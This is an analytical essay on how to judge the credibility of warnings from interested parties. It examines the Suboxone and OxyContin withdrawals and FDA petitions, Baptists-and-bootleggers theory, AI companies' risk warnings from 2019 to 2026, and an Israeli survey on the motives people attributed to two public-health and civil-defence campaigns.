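Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, contains buprenorphine, an opioid that can kill a small child who swallows it. The drug's American seller was Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, which later became Indivior and was then a subsidiary of the British company Reckitt Benckiser Group. Much as in the heater recall, the seller withdrew an old product on safety grounds when it had a newer one to sell.

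The old product was a tablet, usually sold in a bottle of many doses. The new one was a film that dissolves under the tongue, with each strip wrapped separately. Reckitt's exclusive right to sell the tablets had expired, so other companies could apply to sell cheaper generic versions. The film was under patent until 2023.

Pharmacists generally cannot fill a prescription for Suboxone film with a generic tablet. Reckitt would therefore lose fewer sales to generics if it moved patients to the film before generic tablets arrived. According to Public Citizen's *Novel Tactics Impede Generic Competition to Suboxone Tablets*, the film had 70% of the Suboxone market by September 2012.

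Most of the dates below come from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reply to Reckitt's petition. The reply is an exhibit to the *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order Enforcing Civil Investigative* (2014), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, filed in court to obtain company documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | Outside experts advise Reckitt to address accidental swallowing by children |
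| October 2008 | Reckitt applies to sell the film |
| October 2009 | Its exclusive right to sell the tablets ends |
| August 2010 | The FDA approves the film |
| 30 August 2012 | Reckitt tells the FDA that its safety programme is working and proposes no changes |
| 14 September 2012 | Date on the summary of a new study of accidental exposure in children |
| 18 September 2012 | Reckitt tells the FDA it will stop selling the tablets within six months because of the risk to children |
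| 25 September 2012 | Reckitt petitions the FDA to impose new conditions on rival products |
| 22 February 2013 | The FDA rejects the petition and approves two generic tablets |
| March 2013 | Reckitt stops distributing its own tablets |

The petition asked the FDA to refuse to approve any buprenorphine product for treating addiction unless its maker ran an education campaign about the risk to children and packed each dose separately in child-resistant packaging. It also asked the FDA not to approve any generic version of Suboxone until the agency had decided whether Reckitt's tablets had left the market for safety reasons.

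In HMP Global Learning Network's *Reckitt Benckiser official commitment opiate treatment stays strong*, Reckitt's medical director, Tim Baxter, gave an innocent explanation for the timing, saying the petition had coincided with new data on children's exposure. The company did receive the study behind those data between its reassuring report in August and its decision in September. The study found that children were accidentally exposed to Suboxone tablets at 7.8 times the rate for the film.

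Other facts are harder to reconcile with a sudden concern for children. Reckitt had known about the problem since at least 2006, and it kept distributing the tablets for months after declaring them a risk, although an immediate withdrawal could have left patients without treatment. It already sold buprenorphine tablets in single-dose packs abroad, but said that technical difficulties had prevented it from doing so in the United States. Even so, it asked the FDA to make its rivals use packaging that it had never used for its own American tablets.

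### How the FDA answered

The FDA agreed that buprenorphine was dangerous to children and that accidental exposures seemed to be falling. But it found no good evidence that separate packaging or Reckitt's extra education campaign had caused the fall. New warning labels and a patient counselling programme had appeared at about the same time, and the study Reckitt submitted had not tested which measure worked.

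FDA staff also read 187 reports of children's exposure to the drug. Of the 131 that recorded an amount, 112 involved no more than one tablet or strip. Packing doses separately limits how many a child can reach at once, but it would not have reduced the amount swallowed in those 112 cases. Some patients also cut tablets or strips into pieces and stored the leftover pieces outside the packaging.

The FDA said that such packaging might help, encouraged companies to use it and referred the question to the agency responsible for packaging standards. It rejected only the claim that tablets without the packaging were too dangerous to approve.

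The FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (June 2013) confirmed that Reckitt had withdrawn its tablets for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, which allowed the agency to continue approving generic versions.

### What the company admitted and what remained an allegation

In April 2019, a federal grand jury indicted Indivior over an alleged nationwide scheme to increase Suboxone prescriptions. A year later, its subsidiary Indivior Solutions pleaded guilty to a single felony. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*, the subsidiary admitted sending false data in October 2012 to MassHealth, which pays for medical care for people on low incomes in Massachusetts. The data falsely showed that Suboxone film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children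 of any buprenorphine drug in the state.

The admission also revealed that the company wanted MassHealth to pay for the film more widely, and that top executives had overseen the marketing effort. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Indivior's Chief Executive Officer Pleads Guilty* adds that the chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, had asked employees for a strategy to win the film preferred status and counter a competing treatment. Some employees then sent the false figures. Thaxter pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

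MassHealth and the FDA heard similar safety claims within weeks of each other. The FDA checked the company's claims against several other data sources and rejected them. MassHealth announced, two months after receiving the false figures, that it would provide the film to patients with children under six. MassHealth may have had other reasons, but it seems that even professionals can be misled when the interested party supplies the numbers.

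The government also alleged that Reckitt falsely claimed to be withdrawing the tablets for safety reasons and petitioned the FDA to delay generic competition. These allegations bear most directly on motive, but no court ruled on them. Indivior agreed to pay a total of $600 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases. According to the Department of Justice, the civil claims remain allegations except where the company admitted them in its guilty plea.

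Reckitt Benckiser Group, the former parent company, settled for $1.4 billion in 2019. It maintained that it had "acted lawfully at all times", according to infonews.ca's *Reckitt Benckiser pays $1.4 billion in opioid settlement*. The part of the settlement covered by FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Equitable Monetary Relief* (2019) involved no trial and no final decision on the facts. An innocent company might settle to avoid the risk of a conviction, which can exclude a drug maker from federal health programmes. Still, a payment of this size is some evidence that Reckitt doubted it would win.

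The documents show that Indivior lied about child safety to sell the film. They make it likely, but not certain, that it withdrew the tablets and filed the petition for the same reason. Its settlement with the FTC requires it to give the FTC and the FDA all relevant studies and data with any future petition about a drug. Nobody seems to have measured whether doctors or patients believed its later safety warnings less.

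### When profit and a real safety reason coincide

A similar commercial strategy can have a safety reason that the regulator accepts, as with the painkiller OxyContin. The original tablets released the opioid oxycodone slowly, but people who crushed them to snort or inject the drug got the full dose at once, which could be fatal. Purdue Pharma developed a tablet that was harder to crush and stopped shipping the original in August 2010.

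Purdue stood to gain if the FDA called the original OxyContin unsafe. Other companies could not then sell generic copies of it, and the new version had years of patent protection left. Purdue also had a poor record of honesty, since an affiliated company had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. Anyone who judged the safety claim only by its source would have been very suspicious.

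In April 2013, the FDA nevertheless ruled in Purdue's favour, barring generic copies of the original. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that the original's patent expired the same day. According to the FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), laboratory tests showed that the new tablets were harder to crush, break and dissolve, and turned into a thick gel in water, which makes injection difficult. Recreational users also liked the new version less when they snorted it. Because the two versions relieved pain equally well, the FDA concluded that the original no longer had any benefit that justified its extra risk.

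Under its rule, the FDA determines whether a drug "was withdrawn from sale for reasons of safety or effectiveness", which sounds like a question about motive. Purdue's *Citizen Petition* (2012) interpreted it that way, arguing that the FDA needed to find only that Purdue had intended the new version to have a better balance of benefits and risks, and had withdrawn the original for that reason. The FDA instead based its decision on the drugs' properties and what was known about their abuse. Its ruling on Suboxone likewise means that the tablets were safe enough to remain on sale, but does not settle whether Reckitt was sincere.

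A month after the OxyContin decision, the FDA rejected a similar claim about another opioid painkiller, Opana ER. Its maker, Endo, had also introduced a tablet meant to resist crushing and asked the FDA to find that it had withdrawn the original for safety reasons. The FDA refused, partly because people could still prepare the new version for injection.

| | Suboxone tablets | Original OxyContin | Original Opana ER |
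|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Reckitt | Purdue | Endo |
| Danger it cited | Children swallowing the drug | Users crushing the tablets | Users crushing the tablets |
| Newer version | Film in single-dose wrappers | Tablet that resists crushing | Tablet that resists crushing |
| Did the FDA accept the safety reason? | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on generics | FDA could approve them | FDA barred them | Existing ones stayed on sale |

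Even a product that the FDA judges safer may not reduce harm. When the FDA ruled on OxyContin, early studies suggested, but did not confirm, that the new tablets had reduced snorting and injection. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later concluded that many users had switched to heroin, and that this caused roughly as many deaths as the new tablets prevented. The results were worse with the new Opana ER. People injected it, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana in 2015, and Endo withdrew it in 2017 at the FDA's request.

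Again, no one appears to have measured how these decisions affected belief in the companies' later warnings. The effect would be hard to measure in Purdue's case because its role in the opioid epidemic had already damaged its reputation.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of coincidence in a 1983 essay on what he had learned from working on regulation. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking on a Sunday is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers also support the ban and have a financial reason to help keep it in place, because it closes their legal competitors for the day.

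Bootleggers and Baptists need not cooperate or even approve of each other, so bootleggers' support for a rule is little evidence of whether the Baptists are sincere or the rule is good. In 2009, public health officials wanted to prevent flu deaths, and vaccine makers stood to gain from the same pandemic declaration. Fineberg's committee similarly argued that critics who inferred hidden commercial influence had overlooked how strongly public health officials are committed to preventing disease.

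The OxyContin decision also had supporters who did not profit from the drug. In March 2013, attorneys general from 48 US states and territories urged the FDA to make sure that generic painkillers were also hard to abuse. Their support was better evidence of a real problem than Purdue's, although they were not experts on tablets and may have relied partly on the industry's claims.

In the Suboxone case, Reckitt argued for children's safety while standing to gain from the rule it proposed. When no disinterested party is making the same argument, a listener has to look for independent evidence, as the FDA did when it searched poison-centre and hospital data that Reckitt did not control.

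The coalition can also make its honest members less credible after the rule passes. Suppose parents campaign for safer packaging and a drug company secretly pays for their advertisements. If a journalist reveals the payments, people may dismiss the parents' next warning even if every parent was sincere. None of the inquiries or settlements described here measured this effect.

### How often safety petitions fail

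Companies often ask the FDA to delay generic competitors on safety grounds, so new requests can be judged against the record of earlier ones. The law professor Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti reported in 2016 that the FDA had denied 92% of the petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that could delay a generic drug. An earlier study by Carrier and Daryl Wander found that the agency had denied 81% of brand-name companies' petitions against generics in the previous decade.

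These figures justify some suspicion, but they do not show that nine in ten petitions were dishonest. A company may sincerely overrate a risk, which would be a knowledge bias rather than a reporting bias. The FDA must also answer such petitions within 150 days, and it sometimes denies one because it has not finished reviewing the generic drug. It may also share a petition's concern but reject the proposed remedy, as it did with Suboxone.

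A company could profit from filing a petition it expects to lose. Suppose a drug brings in $1 million a day and a petition costs $500,000 to prepare. If the petition has only a 5% chance of delaying a competitor by a month, the expected extra revenue is about $1.5 million. To discourage such petitions, a 2007 law forbids the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health.

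A listener who knew only the 2011–15 record might give a new petition an 8% chance of success. Suppose independent tests then support the company's claim, and such support exists for 80% of successful petitions but only 10% of unsuccessful ones. Her estimate should rise to about 41%. The test percentages are invented, but they illustrate how strong evidence may still leave a claim more likely to fail than succeed when most such claims fail.

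Timing is of limited use in judging motive. Reckitt's petition looks suspicious because it came as generic tablets approached, but Purdue's also came less than a year before its patent expired. Purdue had stopped selling the original nearly three years before the patent expired, which could reflect sincerity, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales would also try to move patients to the new version well before generics arrived.

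A more informative test is whether the company passed up a less profitable way to reduce the danger. Reckitt could have kept selling its American tablets in single-dose packs, if it could overcome the technical problems. The original OxyContin had no such simple fix, because the danger came from the tablet itself. The test would still not identify every false claim, since the danger of Endo's drug also came from the tablet, and the replacement proved dangerous.

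Suboxone's seller lied about how safe its film was for children compared with other products, and a parent who learned this in 2020 might reasonably have stopped believing the company. But buprenorphine, the opioid in Suboxone, still needed to be locked away. Hospital data reviewed by the FDA suggested that American children under six had made about 3,000 emergency visits in 2010 and 2011 after swallowing it.

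## AI companies' warnings from 2019 to 2026

The leading AI companies warn mostly about harms that have not happened yet, from technology they are still building and selling. Their warnings are therefore harder to test than the drug companies' claims about their tablets, which a regulator could check. Many of the warnings have come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes a competing system called Claude. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Critics have questioned the two companies' motives nearly every time they have issued a warning.

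| Date | Warning or safety action | Motive alleged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back its full GPT-2 model | Hype | Ridicule from some researchers |
| May 2023 | Heads of three AI companies sign a statement on extinction | Distraction, regulatory capture | Governments discuss catastrophic risks at a summit |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Hype | A rival's scorn, but officials tell banks to test the model |
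| June 2026 | Both companies propose ways to slow AI development | Fundraising | Critics point to planned stock listings |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns, and its chief executive calls for a slowdown | Hype, distraction, capture | Colleagues agree, but a Pentagon official does not |
| December 2026 | Both companies disclose weaknesses in encryption | Publicity, over a related finding | US and British agencies support the warning |

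### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in fairly fluent English. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. That August, two graduate students released their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2. In November, OpenAI released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

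OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge than most warnings that led to a precaution, because the feared surge in fake news didn't follow even after OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI probably overrated the danger, although it had called the staged release an experiment and said it was unsure of the decision.

This false alarm does not seem to have badly damaged OpenAI's credibility, since governments reached a similar conclusion after its next big warning. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. Some critics saw it as a distraction from present harms or a bid for favourable rules. But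 at a summit in Britain that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

Since 2019, ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, and the statement's signers included eminent professors who ran no AI company. Either of these could have made up for whatever credibility OpenAI lost over GPT-2.

An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause work on more powerful systems, but no leading company did. One signer, Elon Musk, registered his own AI company that month, so a pause would have given him time to catch up. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that the letter closely resembles the warnings of 2026.

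### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting it. Two years later David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Sacks thinks the company's hidden goal is to sideline its competitors. If lawmakers decide that only a few careful companies can handle AI, they might require licences or tests that smaller companies can't afford.

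The accusers had interests of their own. Meta, for example, was giving its models away at the time, and strict rules on releasing models would have hurt it. The companies' responses to actual bills are therefore better evidence than the accusations.

OpenAI mostly opposed AI safety rules. Platformer reports that it lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety standards, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. OpenAI seems to have been trying to avoid burdens on itself more than to impose them on small rivals, although protecting companies from liability in return for safety reports would also serve the industry.

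Anthropic supported a different Californian bill, SB 53, which requires developers to be open about their safety practices. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would be a poor way to hold back start-ups. It could still help Anthropic against large rivals that publish less, and Anthropic had to change little to comply because it already published much of what the law requires.

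### A model held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic gave more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access so they could fix their systems first. It also gave them $100 million worth of free use.

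This looks like a costly signal, because Anthropic was turning away paying customers. But the company also gained publicity, and some of the world's largest companies began using its model. The sacrifice was also short, because two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

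Anyone who remembered GPT-2 might have suspected another false alarm, especially as Amodei had helped to create that model. But this time Anthropic could point to specific software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Software maintainers can check a flaw without trusting the company that reports it.

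Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside experts whether the announcement was hype. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the plan to fix flaws first "a big deal, and really necessary". He works for a cybersecurity firm, which may benefit from alarm about hacking, but he had less at stake than Anthropic.

Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, was more dismissive. Soon after announcing Mythos, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that an elite should control AI. Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat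 to humanity's continued existence.

Officials seem to have taken the warning seriously anyway. Within about a week, there were reports that the Trump administration had urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos and that British financial regulators were rushing to assess the risks.

### Slowdown proposals and stock listings

In early June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to suspend development of the most advanced AI worldwide, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. On 8 June, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development if necessary. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and OpenAI filed on the day of its proposal.

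Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) The Next Web adds that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that week and that both companies were offering customers extra use of their products. It suggests that the companies may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, or may want to be able to say "we warned you" without slowing down.

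The closeness of warnings to launches is weaker evidence than it looks, because launches are so frequent. According to The Star, both companies were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. If each launches one every five weeks, a warning on a random day has a 40% chance of falling within a week of a launch by the same company, and a 64% chance for a launch by either.

A stock listing is much rarer, so that coincidence is stronger evidence of a self-serving motive. But OpenAI had been calling for an international authority since 2023, long before it filed to go public. The planned listings might explain why the companies spoke up that month, but not where the idea came from.

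The proposals also required almost no sacrifice from the companies. Few people expected every competitor to stop at once, so Anthropic could offer to pause on that condition without much risk of having to do it. But a sincere company that feared losing a race would make the same offer, so the offer is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere.

### A resignation in September

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views.

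Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have received his shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

Several people still at the company supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Senior employees may know more about what is coming, but they also tend to own more shares. Outside the company, a senior Pentagon official rejected Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

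The same month, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier", meaning companies should coordinate to slow AI progress. Commentators responded that the warnings were a plot to raise share prices.

### What each motive predicts

Critics often accuse AI companies of several motives at once. The motives predict different behaviour, so it helps to separate them.

| Alleged motive | How a warning would help | What the motive predicts | Does the record fit? |
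|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Dangerous AI sounds powerful | Exaggerated claims about abilities that customers want | Partly. GPT-2 fits, but outsiders could check flaws that Mythos found |
| Distraction | Extinction takes attention from present harms | Little talk of present harms | Poorly. Amodei also warns about jobs |
| Regulatory capture | Costly rules keep out small rivals | Support for rules that small rivals can't meet | Poorly for the bills described above |
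| Fundraising | Investors pay more for technology that could change the world | More warnings before share sales, fewer after | Partly. Warnings grew before the listings, but it is too early to see what follows |

Hype is the hardest motive to rule out, because a true warning about a powerful system also advertises it. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that a warning can work as advertising because customers may think an AI that could wipe out civilisation can surely answer their emails. He counts Coxon's warning as part of this sales pitch, "intentional or not".

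But an unintended benefit doesn't by itself make a warning less believable. In the heater example, suspicion mattered because a self-serving firm would warn about safe cables too. If Coxon would have kept quiet had he thought AI was safe, his warning is no weaker because it happened to help Anthropic's sales. Serazio's argument could still matter if investors prefer founders who sincerely expect AI to transform or destroy the world. Those founders would get the most money and attention, so the public would hear mostly from people who overrate AI's power. This would create a knowledge bias without anyone lying.

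The charge of distraction has a longer academic history. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) cite critics who argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. They examined 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that the documents presented risks as broad and urgent. The documents also spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. A company could benefit from that vagueness, but a close reading of its documents can't show whether it intended to.

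Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, similarly told AFP that the real danger was already present in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Amodei has also warned about jobs, which fits poorly with the claim that companies talk about extinction to keep people from noticing such harms. It fits better with the idea that companies prefer to talk about harms that make their products look powerful, since harms such as plagiarism and water use do not help sell them.

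Fundraising, a suspected motive for the warnings, overlaps with hype but is aimed at investors. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the chief executives' warnings as partly fundraising and partly ego. The same article quotes Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy for executives, on the view that the warnings reflect real concern.

A critic can attribute a company's support for a law to an attempt at regulatory capture, and its opposition to greed. If the critic would accuse the company of self-interest either way, the company's position on the law is not evidence for the accusation.

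### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander answered these charges in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that all the stories about hidden motives are clearly false, and gives three reasons.

His first argument is that experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

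Independent agreement supports the warning whatever the companies' motives, as the consumer group's tests did in the heater example. The survey is weaker evidence than those tests because the researchers did not each measure the danger. Many had read the same arguments, and some may have wanted their field to seem important. A 10% chance with no deadline also does not support Coxon's fear that everyone could be dead by 2030.

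Alexander also lists well-known people who have warned about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Alexander counts both as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise it. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but the list includes only people who went public. Researchers who leave an AI company without such worries rarely make the news, so the survey is better evidence of what experts generally think.

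Alexander points out that LeCun, who is not worried about AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a stake in AI is a reason to doubt warnings about it, it is also a reason to doubt reassurances.

Alexander also argues that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. In a recorded debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition to avoid an arms race. He is therefore very unlikely to have invented the fear to sell Claude, or the idea of coordination to prepare for a stock listing.

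The argument is weaker for Altman, whose 2015 blog post appeared only months before OpenAI was founded. In May of that year, he emailed Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI. On WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Andrew Marantz describes the pitch as the good guys beating a rival, which could be China or Google. Warning about AI helped Altman start his company, so the post's early date doesn't show that he had nothing to gain.

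A sincere belief can later become useful to the company that holds it. A company that really fears AI still chooses when to mention that fear, how strongly to put it and which laws to propose. Amodei's record from 2013 can't show whether a planned share sale influenced any of those choices in 2026. The record does give a listener less reason to suspect that he is hiding his real view, but she may still wonder whether thirteen years among people with the same fear have distorted it.

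Finally, Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings certainly have drawbacks for the companies, since AI is already unpopular with voters and Axios reports that several chief executives privately fear a movement to ban it. Regulatory capture would be an especially poor plan for Anthropic, because Sacks was part of the administration whose rules it supposedly hoped to shape. The US government had also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

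A message that frightens the public can still impress investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in the spring, but its fast-growing revenue alone could explain that investment. Companies also try plans that backfire, as when Indivior's use of false figures on child safety ended in guilty pleas.

Alexander's first two arguments make it unlikely that the companies made up the danger. They don't rule out the more modest suspicion that commercial interests influenced some of the warnings, which is harder to refute.

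### Warning about AI while building it

In the experiments on climate advisers, an adviser who wasted energy at home lost far more credibility than scientists lost by campaigning. AI companies face a similar problem because they continue to develop a technology they describe as potentially fatal.

AI companies have also weakened their promises to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to The Star, the new version separates the limits Anthropic will keep on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but won't commit to alone. In a report covered by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges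 to pause if their systems became too dangerous.

The institute gave Anthropic its highest grade, a C+. Several of its reviewers have long worried about advanced AI, so they may have graded harshly, but readers can compare the old and new policies themselves.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The group, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all agree about the danger.

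Amodei has long argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. On this view, a company that stopped alone would lose influence without making anyone safer, and a pause is worthwhile only if it binds everyone.

The more convincing that argument is, the less the company's decision to keep building should count against its sincerity. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the company doesn't believe its own warnings, and that an insincere company would certainly keep building. If half of all sincere companies would stop, this company's decision to continue should raise her suspicion to 46%. If only one in ten would stop, because the rest accept Amodei's argument, her suspicion should rise to 32%.

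Dropping a pledge hurts the credibility of a company's promises more than that of its warnings. Anthropic's change of policy is a good reason to doubt the next commitment to pause, since the company gave up the last one as competition grew. But the change is very little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, just as the climate adviser's heating bill was little evidence about a carbon tax.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

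On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Rumours had spread beforehand. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and alarmed talk among cryptographers.

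Walsh (2026) responded the next day in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*. He complained that security staff had wasted time on the rumours and called the conduct of employees at both companies "nefarious". He was right that the finding posed no practical threat, and both independent cryptographers and Anthropic agreed.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to switch immediately to quantum-resistant encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic explained part of the reason on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's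 earlier papers.

Someone who had accepted Walsh's view on Tuesday could easily have made the mistake of dismissing Saturday's statement as another stunt. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid". Both agencies have their own experts and don't profit from making AI look powerful.

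The companies also acted in line with their own advice by promising to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. The American and British authorities' goal for such upgrades is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The statement was calmer than one would expect if the companies were seeking publicity, although it still advertised what their models could do. The companies also used the statement to argue against slowing research like their own, which served another of their interests.

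The disclosure still went badly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls it messy and confusing. Neither the companies nor the US government named the affected standards or said how badly they were weakened, and speculation grew increasingly dire. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. The White House shared the companies' statement, and a US official told people they did not need to hoard food.

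The companies had a good reason for withholding the details, which could have helped attackers. But without them, outsiders couldn't check the mathematics and had to trust the companies and the agencies. Any damage the earlier rumours had done to the companies' credibility therefore mattered more than it would have if the evidence had been public.

### Commentators' scorn and public belief

These cases show that critics repeatedly suspected the companies' motives, but they don't show that the public believed later warnings less as a result. Most of the people quoted here are rivals, officials, employees or professional commentators, and journalists seek out people with strong opinions. Someone who calls a warning marketing may not have believed the previous one either.

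The public reactions do not measure belief either. Many people who saw Coxon's post may have laughed at it. The investors who sold Bitcoin were responding to rumours and the NSA as well as the companies, and some may have sold only because they expected others to.

Accounts differ on how the warnings have affected public opinion. Platformer argued in April that the public increasingly believes AI leaders and is appalled by what they describe. In August, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He blamed decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and said the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

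Both accounts could be partly right, because disliking AI is different from disbelieving warnings about it. People who take the warnings seriously have more reason to dislike the companies, but people who think the warnings are a sales pitch may also dislike the companies for that reason.

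## Surveys of the motives people attribute to those who warn

Pollsters can ask ordinary people, not just critics and rivals, why they think someone issued a warning. If pollsters also ask whether those people believed the warning or acted on it, researchers can compare these responses with the motives people named.

### Two campaigns in Israel

In late 2009 and 2010, Israel's Ministry of Health offered the public a free swine flu vaccine, and the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, distributed gas masks in case of a chemical or biological attack. In March 2011, interviewers for *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies* asked 2,018 adults why they thought the authorities had launched each campaign.

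Respondents chose between four explanations. The first two were that the authorities wanted to protect the public, either because they foresaw the danger or despite being unsure about it. The third was that they were unsure and wanted to avoid blame, and the fourth was that ulterior interests influenced them. The table combines the first two.

| | Flu vaccine | Gas masks |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities wanted to protect the public | 62.9% | 64.4% |
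| They wanted to cover themselves | 17.6% | 20.2% |
| Ulterior interests influenced them | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| No answer | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| Respondents who said they complied | 21.9% | 56.1% |
| Actual uptake among the public | about 13% | about 32% |

The published paper reverses the two campaigns' figures for self-protection and ulterior interests. They are switched back here because they otherwise don't match the paper's own totals.

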